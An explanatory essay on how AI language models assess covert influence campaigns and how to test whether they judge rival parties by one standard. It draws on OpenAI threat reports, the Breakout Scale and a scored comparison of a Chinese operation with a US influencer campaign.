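# Judging rival influence campaigns by one standard: how AI models can do it and how to test whether they do

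## Influence campaigns and the models that now assess them

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what an audience believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and hired firms run such operations, mostly through social media accounts that pose as ordinary people or news outlets. Until recently, human investigators decided which accounts belonged to an operation. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of that work, and anyone can ask a chatbot for a verdict. The models may or may not apply the same criteria to a Chinese campaign and an American one, or to campaigns by two parties in the same country.

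In a typical request, an analyst pastes a few dozen posts from X into a model and asks whether they are propaganda, who is behind them and how serious they are. The posts complain that data centres are pushing up household electricity bills, and some link to genuine news stories about the auctions in which a grid operator buys future generating capacity. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described posts of this kind in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a report on two groups of accounts that it traced to the People's Republic of China (PRC). The operators had used ChatGPT to write the posts, so OpenAI's staff could see more than the analyst can. The operators typed their instructions in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs that hid their location, and asked for comments in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds.

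The party's name can affect the wording of the first answer. Plenty of Americans sincerely believe that data centres raise their bills, and OpenAI itself called the debate legitimate. A model may still call posts making this claim a "narrative" if it is told that a Chinese contractor wrote them, and a complaint if it is told that a consumer group in Ohio did. Part of that difference is fair, since the consumer group signs its name and the contractor does not. But an American contractor who hid in the same way should get the same answer as the Chinese one, unless the stated criteria give a reason to treat them differently.

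The posts themselves contain very little evidence of who was behind them. OpenAI used the operators' prompts and a work report they had uploaded to judge that the accounts likely originated in China and that the operators likely worked for a private technology company with provincial-government clients. For the second group, it said it could not establish the operators' precise affiliation. A model given only the posts has neither the prompts nor the report. If it names China anyway, the answer probably comes from its prior, which is the probability it assigned to the claim before seeing the posts. A model trained on many reports about Chinese and Russian operations will have a high prior for those two countries.

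OpenAI grades the seriousness of campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. It put the second group in Category One, the lowest, and found no meaningful spread for the data-centre posts either. It still argued that both campaigns mattered because they showed what Chinese operators intended towards an industry that Beijing treats as strategic, and it presented the report as a defence against "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". Unlike the Breakout score, this argument depends on who ran the campaign, and OpenAI itself relies on those data centres. The argument may still be right, since a state's known plans can affect how much a failed campaign matters. But a model that has learned the vocabulary without the reasoning could rate one side's failed campaigns as threats and dismiss the other side's.

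### What the terms cover

Propaganda is communication designed to move an audience toward its sponsor's aims. It may be open or covert, true or false. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024) adopts the standard textbook definition by Garth Jowett and Victoria O'Donnell, which describes a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions" and requires neither lies nor secrecy. An army recruiting poster qualifies. The word is therefore a weaker accusation than it sounds, and a model that reserves it for hostile states is adding a criterion that the definition does not contain.

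Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for networks of accounts that work together and mislead people about who they are. The term concerns conduct, so a network can break the rule while posting only accurate news. A takedown is a platform's removal of such a network, often with an announcement that names a country of origin. Attribution is the further step of making a reasoned claim about who ran or ordered the campaign, with a stated degree of confidence. In a report on attributing Russian operations, NATO analysts use technical, behavioural and contextual evidence. They list undermining the adversary's legitimacy among their aims, so even an accurate attribution can be part of the contest it describes.

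Influence operations also need to be distinguished from things that resemble them. Open state media is the easiest case, because the sponsor is public. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) places such outlets on a spectrum from editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC to state-controlled ones such as Russia's RT, using grades from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses funding, ownership and editorial control. A Western government's outlets can also be graded as controlled. In 2025 the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from the independent side to the controlled side. As a result, 58% of the English-language American state-media pages collected for the paper count as controlled, whereas none would have under the earlier grade.

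Covert networks hide their sponsors, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an elaborate example, the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community with an Israeli street address. ChatGPT users in Russia promoted the institute while telling the model to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI judged it "very likely" that the campaign came from Russia but could not determine how the operators were related to a handful of real people in Israel who may also have represented the institute.

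Paid advocacy, such as lobbying or political advertising, becomes a covert operation when the client is hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) traced thousands of short comments praising the Philippine president, Bongbong Marcos, or attacking his vice-president to Comm&Sense Inc, a commercial marketing company in the Philippines. The accounts that posted them had few or no followers. No foreign state appears in the case, which makes it a counterexample when a model treats "influence operation" as nearly synonymous with "foreign".

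Covert operators copy ordinary opinion. A sincere person and a hired one can post the same sentence about electricity prices. The difference is who controls the account and whether that person is honest about it, and a batch of pasted text seldom shows either.

### Who makes these judgements, and where models come in

Platforms hold the best technical evidence. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university team that studied these campaigns, lists data that platforms can see and outsiders cannot: IP addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. She notes that these signals might show that a network operated from China without showing whether the Chinese government directed it. AI companies' threat teams see the operators' instructions and sometimes their internal paperwork,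 but they cannot always verify what operators write. One user in OpenAI's 2025 report claimed in a prompt to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, and OpenAI had no independent evidence that this was true.

Governments and alliances also investigate influence campaigns. NATO StratCom COE's *Virtual Manipulation Brief 2025* (2025), from a research centre that works on strategic communications for the alliance, drew on ten platforms and estimated that about 7.9% of the interactions it tracked showed statistical signs of coordination. Kremlin-aligned bursts of messages were roughly twice as frequent as pro-Western ones. The centre deserves credit for counting both sides, but it set out to study operations aimed at NATO, Ukraine, the European Union and the United States, and a tracker built around those targets may detect one side's activity better than the other's.

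Research groups look across platforms and often judge a campaign's seriousness by a different measure. The Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University followed 11 fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The stories contained words such as "Cartier" that nobody had previously used about him, so the researchers could count how much of the talk on X came from each one. The Hub's directors told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that the stories made up on average about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the week after their release. That is a large effect on what people discussed, but it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Many campaigns get far less attention. The research firm Graphika found in *Cheap Tricks* that some AI-enabled operations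 rely on mass-produced, low-quality posts that attract minimal engagement.

Models already assist this work. In its 2025 report, OpenAI described AI as a "force multiplier" for its expert investigators, and in August 2026 it said one of its goals was to build tools to detect, investigate and expose covert operations. It has not published which steps the models perform, so outsiders cannot tell whether they only sort posts or also suggest who is behind a campaign.

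Other assessments use no human rater. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had a small model score political replies for ideology and tone in 115,200 separate calls. People do something similar when they ask a chatbot about a news story. Jessica Brandt's *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a fake video that accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. It appeared in October 2026, the day after early voting began in the state. The video was linked to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods.

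### How a model arrives at a rating

A language model computes, for each next token (a word or piece of a word), a probability that depends on all the text before it. If the prompt asks how propagandistic a post is from 1 to 5, each digit receives some probability. Software can then read off the likeliest digit, or take the average weighted by probability:

rating = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

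If the probabilities of scores 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.15, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.05, the likeliest score is 3 and the average is 3.15. If changing the country named in the prompt shifts them to 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.10, the average rises to 3.35, but an analyst who reads only the likeliest score would still see a 3. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the average was the more accurate reading in 92 of 120 comparisons. Many judging set-ups, including Olejnik's, have the model write a short rationale before the score. Olejnik reran all the scoring with the random element in word choice switched off, and the median change was at most 0.03 on a five-point scale. This suggests that randomness had little effect on the scores, but it doesn't rule out bias, because a model can consistently favour one side.

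How a country's name shifts a model's probabilities depends largely on the words that surrounded it in training, and governments wrote some of those words. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large open training corpus and matched 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, 1.64% of the total, to media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. They then trained an open model, Llama-2-13b, further on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Llama-2 is an old model, but the problem has not obviously faded. In a follow-up, co-author Messing found that newer models complete memorised state-media phrases at substantially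 higher rates than the models in the paper.

How much this matters depends on the language. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 0.19% of pages in English web data in 2025, compared with 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. In English, the tilt is more likely to come from ordinary journalism, think-tank papers and threat reports, which describe Russia and China in their own terms. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English and finds that they rate some political figures very differently, although the comparison cannot separate the effect of language from that of region or company policy.

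A similar pattern appears in domestic politics. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked three models, all since superseded, to rate the reliability of 2,302 news sites from their homepages. Among outlets that the rating company NewsGuard had judged reliable, the models were much more likely to call right-leaning ones unreliable than left-leaning or centrist ones. Because the comparison relies on NewsGuard's ratings, it shows that the models disagreed unevenly with one set of human experts, but it doesn't prove that they applied different standards to different outlets.

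### From open archives to brief notices

From 2018 to 2022, outsiders could check much of this work. Twitter in particular released archives of accounts it had removed. DiResta counts more than 70 analyses of takedowns and coordinated operations that the Stanford team published between 2019 and 2024. The analyses covered networks linked to Russia, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, among others, and covert operations by contractors linked to the Pentagon.

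Outside scrutiny of the last release under the old arrangement added evidence about how much engagement the posts received. On 26 October 2022 Twitter gave researchers the posts of six networks aimed at the US midterm elections, three of which it had connected to China and three to Iran. The Stanford team and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined 705,864 tweets and found that 592,333 of them, about 84%, had received no likes. DiResta summarized the lesson as "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact".

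Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after that release. According to DiResta, within months congressional investigators and others had recast contact between platforms, researchers and officials as a censorship scheme, and platforms and researchers largely stopped working together. Stanford's Observatory closed, as did the State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose job was to counter foreign propaganda. Sarah Rogers, the department's under secretary for public diplomacy, maintains that the center took part in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta, who helped run the project in question, replies that the center sent it 15 relevant tips, that its team judged nine worth passing to a platform, and that none included a removal request. She is a party to the dispute, but she links to the full documents.

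Disclosure of influence campaigns continues, but there is less of it, and AI companies now publish some of the most detailed accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) continues a series that is two and a half years old, and DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) opens with Anthropic's findings on Iranian state propagandists who used Claude. By contrast, when X announced a network of roughly 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in August 2026, it gave little detail about what most of them did. AI models have begun to supply more of the verdicts on such campaigns, while fewer outsiders can check a verdict against the underlying data.

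Anyone who relies on those verdicts needs to know what it takes to judge rival campaigns by one standard, meaning the same criteria and the same evidence threshold for every party. One government may run more covert networks than another, so a single standard can produce unequal numbers of guilty verdicts. Readers also need to know how someone who did not build the model can test whether it applies the same standard when only the name of the party changes.

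## The features of a campaign that a fair judge should score

A judge needs written criteria to apply the same ones to every party. Investigators already share a rough list, much of which goes back to Camille François, who was then at Graphika. Her paper *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019) separated three features of a deceptive campaign: who runs it, how they spread it and what it contains. She wanted to reconcile institutions that each focused on a different feature. American public debate was mostly about actors, technology companies had built their rules around behaviour, and governments worried most about content.

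One of her examples is an early Russian hoax. On 11 September 2014, Twitter accounts spread reports of toxic fumes from a chemical incident in St Mary Parish, Louisiana, with fake videos and a dedicated website. Officials soon recognised the story as a hoax. It later became clear that the accounts had coordinated to imitate a local panic. The major platforms and the US government took a few more years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg, had run them. A judge could have scored the campaign's content and behaviour long before the actor was confirmed.

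### Content, behaviour and actor

Content is the easiest feature to observe, since every user can read the posts. The evidence is the claims, the sources behind them and any doctored images or audio. A judge can score most of this blind, with all party labels removed, because whether a recording is forged doesn't depend on who made it. But platforms often remove campaigns for reasons other than content. In March 2019 Facebook took down 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines. Later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs, but Facebook said it had acted because the people behind the accounts coordinated with one another and used fake accounts.

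Behaviour covers the techniques that make a few people look like many, such as bots, paid engagement and troll farms. The evidence includes account creation dates, posting times and repeated wording. In its June 2026 report on Chinese operations, OpenAI linked two sets of X accounts partly because both had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts quoting that post appeared inauthentic, dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. A judge can score these facts without knowing which country is behind the accounts. Getting the evidence is harder, because platforms see far more of it than outsiders do. A fair scoring sheet therefore needs an "unknown" option, or a judge will fill the gaps with guesses about the party.

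Some laws already define bad behaviour without reference to political party. François cites California's bot law, which forbids anyone to use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A person who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

A judge can score much about the actor without knowing its name, including whether the operator conceals its identity, works for a client it doesn't disclose, or is in a different country from the people it pretends to be. François defines manipulative actors by their intent and concealment, not their nationality. The location test considers only whether the operator and persona are in different countries, so an American team posing as Peruvians gets the same score as a Russian team doing so. A judge needs the name only for matters such as the operator's past conduct.

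Rules about types of actor can still be applied unevenly, because someone has to decide which type each organisation belongs to. In August 2019 Twitter stopped selling advertising to state-controlled media but continued to sell it to independent, taxpayer-funded broadcasters. François expected the company to have difficulty telling them apart. If it gave friendly governments' broadcasters the benefit of the doubt, it would be applying a neutral rule in a biased way.

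### Distribution and effect

The ABC scheme does not distinguish a false story that nobody reads from one that reaches a parliament. Alexandre Alaphilippe, writing for the American think tank Brookings, proposed adding D for distribution. A 2020 series by James Pamment for the Carnegie Endowment used "degree" for much the same thing and added "effect", which produced ABCDE. *ABCDE Framework*, a guide from the counter-disinformation group Debunk.org, uses "degree" for how the content spread and which audiences it reached, and "effect" for the overall impact and whom it affects. EU DisinfoLab, a research group, compared several frameworks and found that they discuss impact under different names, including "effect", "degree" and "effectiveness". Two analysts who both report a high impact may therefore have measured different things.

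A judge can score distribution without knowing the party by counting views, shares by real users and articles in outside publications. Follower numbers are less dependable. In an earlier case, OpenAI found an X account called Focus Lens News with 17,000 followers. The account was created under another name in 2014, tweeted for three days and then posted nothing until 2024. OpenAI interpreted this as a sign that the account had been hijacked and warned against trusting its follower count.

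Effect is much harder to establish. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence means a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign:

effect = what people did − what they would have done without the campaign

Investigators can sometimes observe how an audience behaved after seeing a campaign's posts. They almost never know how it would have behaved otherwise, because finding out would require a comparable audience that didn't see the posts. Without that comparison, the right score for effect will usually be "unknown". A judge could in principle score effect without knowing which country ran the campaign, but a judge who does know can easily assume an effect because the country has a reputation for skilful propaganda.

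OpenAI's investigators avoid this problem by treating spread as a sign of probable impact. Ben Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for Brookings, set out the categories they use, and he is now OpenAI's principal investigator. He wanted a measure that relied on observable evidence and was available as soon as an operation came to light:

| Category | What the operation has done |
|---|---|
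| One | Spread in one community on one platform |
| Two | Spread in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
| Three | Spread in several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Broken out of social media, with mainstream media amplifying it |
| Five | Gained amplification from high-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates |
| Six | Triggered a policy response or other concrete action, or included a call for violence |

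These definitions don't depend on the operator's nationality, so the scale is unusually suitable for comparing rivals. But its top category mixes two kinds of evidence, because a call for violence puts an operation in Category Six on the basis of content, no matter how few people saw it.

The scale also misses operations that don't seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and cites a service that Anthropic exposed in April 2025, which used fake personas to promote clients' political narratives. Anthropic thought such cases called for additional measures of relationship-building and community integration. OpenAI had a similar problem with the operation behind Focus Lens News. The company placed the public-facing part at the low end of Category Two but said it had too little evidence to assess the operation's social engineering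 (attempts to manipulate particular people into cooperating).

### The operations that OpenAI rated Four and Five

Most of the operations in OpenAI's reports score 1 or 2. The exceptions are two operations OpenAI described in October 2026, a Russian one it called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it called "Bogus Bylines". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, gives ratings of 5 for Dark Clark and 4 for Bogus Bylines.

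The Dark Clark operation was named after "Mia Clark", a fake persona who fronted the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Local recruits, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced much of its published research. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

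The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. In one, they claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake email from Lima's regional education authority in May 2026. The email told schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet then reported that one such event had taken place at a school. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. That response raised the operation to Category Five.

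The rating rests on outside evidence as well as the operators' own account. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and it looked for news stories, fact-checks and official denials. In Bolivia, for example, the group released fake audio of a water-company employee saying the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, and the government issued a denial.

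Dark Clark could arguably even be Category Six. If a school held an event because of a forged instruction, that looks like a "concrete action", and a government's denial might count as a policy response. OpenAI's more cautious reading is defensible, since a denial changes no policy and the school event was small. But the boundary is vague enough that a judge could read it generously for one country and strictly for another. A judge who keeps Dark Clark at Five should also keep an American operation at Five if it fools a school and draws a government denial.

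Bogus Bylines consisted of seven invented journalists who pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under their names in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, so the large following indicates the potential audience but is weak evidence of how many people saw them.

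Category Four requires amplification by mainstream media, and the outlets differed in how well they fit. The London-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites. The American site Daily Kos carried posts in a community section where anyone can publish without prior staff review. An article that an editor accepted is better evidence of breakout than a post the operator uploaded. OpenAI's rating therefore depends on counting small specialist outlets as mainstream media, and a fair judge would have to count them the same way when a Western public-relations firm places the articles.

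The Iranian operators also posted batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated these separately, as Category Two. The operators' two activities received different scores because they spread differently. A model that assigned a single threat level to "Iran" would miss that difference.

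The scores can also mislead readers who take them for a measure of harm. Johnson's article calls them ratings of severity, but they measure how far a campaign spreads. The Chinese network in OpenAI's June report also tried to harass Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", and ChatGPT refused to write the personal attacks. A successful campaign of that kind could seriously harm one person while staying in Category One.

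### Two campaigns about American AI

Rival campaigns are easier to compare when they addressed the same public on the same subject at about the same time, as two did here. One was run by the Chinese network behind the posts about electricity bills, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon". The other, an American campaign, was run by Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

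In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that Build American AI was paying influencers to promote American AI and warn about China. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises the main findings, and the newsletter essay *The Influence Machine* adds details. The marketing agency SM4 offered lifestyle creators on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 a video, and wanted creators with left-of-centre audiences. Build American AI's brief included sample scripts about China taking American jobs, one of which ended with the speaker declaring that they were on "Team USA". Viewers would see someone they followed giving a personal opinion, without being told who had paid for it.

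The comparison covers the Chinese posts about data centres and the American influencer videos. Other activity by the same organisations needs separate scores, because otherwise a judge could add the harassment of Li Ying to the Chinese total while leaving out the allegations against the American network. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page by opponents of Leading the Future, alleges that the super PAC ran a false-flag Twitter account and funded a news site that passed off AI as human journalists. If those allegations are true, the wider network used false identities too, but that doesn't show that the influencers did.

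In the table, 0 means absent or negligible, 1 means limited and 2 means clearly present. Some cells have no score because the published evidence doesn't support one.

| Feature | Data Center Bandwagon | Build American AI videos | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | 2: operators posed as Americans | 0: real creators spoke as themselves | Yes |
| Hidden sponsor | 2: concealed contractor and client | 2: undisclosed funding | No |
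| Coordination | 2: one team ran the activity | 2: one agency, brief and set of sample scripts | No |
| Foreign origin | 2: likely run from China for a US audience | 0: US group and US audience | Yes |
| False claims about the issue | No score: none shown | No score: none shown | No |
| Spending | No score: unknown | No score: $5,000 a video, total unknown | Cannot tell |
| Reach | 0: no meaningful breakout | 1: access to existing audiences, views unknown | Probably |

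The clearest difference in conduct is the use of false identities. The Chinese operators invented people. Their work reports describe building trustworthy "daily life" personas for Facebook, keeping backup accounts and separating the accounts' activity so that the platform wouldn't notice the coordination. The American creators were real people, and viewers could look up their other videos. A judge should penalise the invented personas only once. A judge could easily count the same lie again under "truth of claims" and "coordination", which would make the Chinese campaign look worse without any further evidence.

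Both campaigns hid the sponsor, which is a problem even though the American creators were real people. The Latin American researchers in Dark Clark were also real, and apparently sincere. If hiding a Russian employer behind them counts as deception, so does hiding an American political group behind a lifestyle influencer. *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) documents that Build American AI also argues for data centres openly, under its own name. That makes the group less secretive overall, but someone watching a sponsored video still isn't told that the group paid for it.

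The TikTok and Instagram videos could evidently have disclosed their sponsor. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026 by Model Republic, an outlet critical of the industry, examined a separate set of promotions on X. It concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid, mostly without saying so, but one post was labeled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. A similar label on the TikTok and Instagram videos would have lowered their score for a hidden sponsor to 0 or 1.

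Whether the two campaigns tie on coordination depends on how the judge defines it. Both had central direction and more than one voice, so they tie on a broad definition. Under François's narrower definition, making a few people look like many, the Chinese campaign scores higher because its operators invented the speakers. The American campaign paid separate, real people to deliver a shared message, which exaggerated how much independent support the message had. Either definition is reasonable if the judge chooses it before scoring.

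Neither the Chinese nor the American campaign's claims have been proven false. The Chinese operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a legitimate regional newspaper's reporting about electricity auctions, and OpenAI did not show that the claim about household bills was false. OpenAI did call posts alleging a leak of ChatGPT user data "entirely false", but those came from other accounts in a different campaign. The American scripts about lost jobs were partly predictions, and nobody has shown them to be false either. A model that calls only the Chinese posts "disinformation" treats them as proven false when they have not been.

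If OpenAI's attribution to China is right, the campaigns differ in whether they had a foreign origin. OpenAI presents that attribution as likely, not certain. People dispute whether this difference should matter, a question tied to the larger argument over moral equivalence between governments. The table records only that a team in one country posed as members of the public in another.

Comparing the campaigns on the available spending figures would be unfair, because none of those figures is the budget for the influencer videos. Leading the Future had more than $140 million in contributions and commitments, and Build American AI has claimed cash reserves of $50 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations by AI companies and executives to industry-affiliated political groups at over $180 million before the midterms. A judge who uses these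 figures anyway should also count the budgets of the Chinese provincial governments that probably hired the contractor. It would be better to leave spending unscored until someone finds the cost of each campaign.

The American campaign probably had greater reach, though the evidence is limited. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI rated its two Chinese cases 1 and 2. OpenAI's report gives the 1 to the other campaign, so the 2 presumably belongs to Data Center Bandwagon, whose content appeared on several platforms. The American videos appeared on at least two platforms, which also suggests Category Two, or Three if the creators reached several distinct communities. The American campaign scores one point higher in the table because its creators already had followers, while the Chinese posts gained little authentic engagement. Published viewing figures could change that score.

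An influencer who is paid to deliver a campaign's message is part of the operation, and breakout begins when people outside the operation repeat the message without payment. The high profile of the influencers paid by the American campaign is therefore not a reason to put the campaign in Category Five. The same rule should apply when a Russian contractor pays the influencer.

### How the weights can decide the verdict

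To turn the table into a ranking, a judge has to decide how much each feature matters. One way is to multiply every score by a weight, written w, and add up the results. Hidden sponsorship and coordination then drop out of the comparison, because the two campaigns have equal scores on them. Three features remain:

Chinese total − American total = 2·w(false identity) + 2·w(foreign origin) − 1·w(reach)

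With every weight set at 1, the difference is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and the Chinese campaign looks worse. If the judge instead gives foreign origin no weight, keeps false identity at 1 and raises reach to 3, the difference is 2 + 0 − 3 = −1. The American campaign now looks worse, although the facts about both campaigns are the same.

Both sets of weights are defensible. A judge most concerned about covert foreign interference will give weight to origin, while one most concerned about how many people a hidden advertiser can reach will give weight to reach. The comparison is unfair if the judge sees the names first and then chooses the set that produces the preferred answer. A judge can also skew the result through the handling of missing data. For example, entering a 2 for American spending and treating the unknown Chinese figure as 0 reduces the equal-weight difference from 3 to 1.

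The choice of definition can have an even larger effect, because it may exclude a campaign before any scoring begins. A paper for the Atlantic Council (2021) defines geopolitical influence operations as activities that a state coordinates or supports in its own interests. The Chinese campaign probably meets that definition and the American one doesn't, unless someone shows that a government supported it. In August 2026 OpenAI defined covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion without revealing the true identity or intentions of those behind them. That definition doesn't mention a state, and both campaigns plausibly meet it. Campaign Legal Center uses "influence operation" even for the AI industry's open political spending. By contrast, Meta's category of coordinated inauthentic behaviour fits accounts with invented owners much better than it fits real creators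 who concealed a payment.

These definitions serve different purposes, and an organisation that studies state conflict has good reason to exclude domestic lobbying. But a model that uses the state-based definition when the label is American and the concealment-based one when the label is Chinese isn't applying either consistently. It might call the Chinese campaign serious because it was foreign and the American one minor because the speakers were real, or it might stress American money and the tiny audience for the Chinese posts. Each explanation could sound sensible and be accurate about the facts it cites, so a reader who sees only one can't tell whether the model's criteria depend on the label.

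Fixing the features, definitions and weights before revealing the names takes away that freedom. The Chinese campaign may still come out worse, as it does with equal weights, because its operators invented people and posed as the public of another country. But both campaigns must receive the same mark for hidden sponsorship.

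## What it means to apply one standard

Applying one standard means using the same criteria, evidence threshold and vocabulary for every party. For example, a Chinese contractor and an American political group should get the same mark for hiding a sponsor.

A judge can break the rule in one respect while keeping it in the others. Suppose a model counts fake accounts against everyone, but calls a network state-run at 60% probability when the suspect is China and only at 90% when the suspect is the United States. If it considers an American network 80% likely to be state-run, it withholds a verdict that it would give a Chinese network on weaker evidence. Another model might use the same criteria and threshold for both governments but write that one "spreads narratives" while the other "communicates its position".

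The rule can also be written as a formula:

verdict = f(x)

Here x stands for everything the stated criteria count and the evidence for it. The party's name isn't part of x. If a criterion concerns the party's conduct, such as whether it has threatened critics, the judge has to ask that question about every party. A party's record may also help show what probably happened, which affects the strength of the evidence but not the threshold.

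Applying one standard to two countries doesn't mean accusing them equally often. Suppose a judge examines 100 suspicious networks from each country, and 40 from the first and 10 from the second are covert operations. A judge who catches 80% of the real operations and never accuses an innocent network will accuse 32 networks from the first country and 8 from the second. To equalise the totals, the judge would have to drop 24 correct findings against the first country or add 24 against the second. At least 22 of those additions would be false, because the judge missed only two real operations there.

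Applying one standard also doesn't require neutrality, in the sense of never siding with anyone. Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, criticises "bothsiderism", the expectation that every side should get equal representation even when one is plainly in the wrong. A judge who treats an accurate report and a forged one as equally credible is neutral but inaccurate. A model that declines to assess any campaign is consistent but useless. If it declines only when the campaign is American, it has a double standard, even if it never writes anything false.

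Two judges can also disagree without either having a double standard. Appel, Pan and Roberts separate three explanations for American partisans' disagreements about removing misinformation. People may disagree about what is false (a "fact gap"), want to keep falsehoods that help their own party ("party promotion"), or differ on whether platforms should remove falsehoods at all (a "preference gap"). Only party promotion is a double standard. In an experiment with false headlines that favoured one party or the other, they found a clear preference gap between Democrats and Republicans, along with weaker signs that Democrats engaged in party promotion. So a model that seems too lenient towards one side may be applying a lenient rule to everyone, and we can't tell from a single verdict.

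### The argument for like verdicts

The case for giving two rival campaigns the same verdict has three premises:

1. Like cases deserve like verdicts.
2. A party's name is not itself a fault.
3. These two campaigns are alike in every relevant feature.
4. Therefore these two campaigns deserve the same verdict.

Nearly everyone would agree that similar cases should be judged alike, partly because the principle has little practical effect until someone says which features are relevant. Philosophical work on hypocrisy helps explain why breaking it is morally wrong as well as inconsistent. In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller describe hypocrisy as making an unjustified exception of oneself. They argue that hypocrites reject the impartiality of morality, and with it the equality of persons, and so lose their standing to blame others for the same fault.

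Fritz and Miller write about people, and extending their view to states takes further argument. But a government that runs fake accounts while condemning a rival's seems to make the kind of exception they describe. Its hypocrisy may give the rival a reason to reject its criticism, but it doesn't affect whether the rival's accounts are fake. A model asked whether the accusation is true should therefore give the same answer whoever made it.

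A model usually isn't a party to these disputes, so if it judged one side more leniently, its fault would be favouritism more than hypocrisy. ChatGPT would come closer to hypocrisy if it judged Build American AI leniently, because OpenAI's president backs the super PAC affiliated with that group.

### Aims, regimes and wars

The premise that a name is not itself a fault faces a serious objection. Names stand for facts, and some of those facts may matter morally. "Russia" brings to mind the invasion of Ukraine, and "China" brings to mind a one-party state. Someone who judges a Russian campaign more harshly than a Ukrainian one may be responding to the invasion rather than to the country's name.

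One form of the objection concerns a campaign's aims. *Precis of How Propaganda Works* (Stanley, 2016) summarises a theory in which propaganda can be good or bad. "Supporting propaganda" uses a political ideal to arouse unreasoned emotion in the service of that ideal. "Undermining propaganda" invokes an ideal for a goal that tends to damage it, as when American Southerners defended secession and a slave society in the name of freedom. Stanley also describes "civic rhetoric", which tries to widen empathy and bring a society closer to its democratic ideals. One example is *Shuffle Along*, a 1921 Broadway show by Black writers. Its title led white audiences to expect a familiar stereotype, and its music then showed them how much the stereotype left out. If Stanley is right, two campaigns that use similar methods could deserve different verdicts if one expands empathy and the other erodes it.

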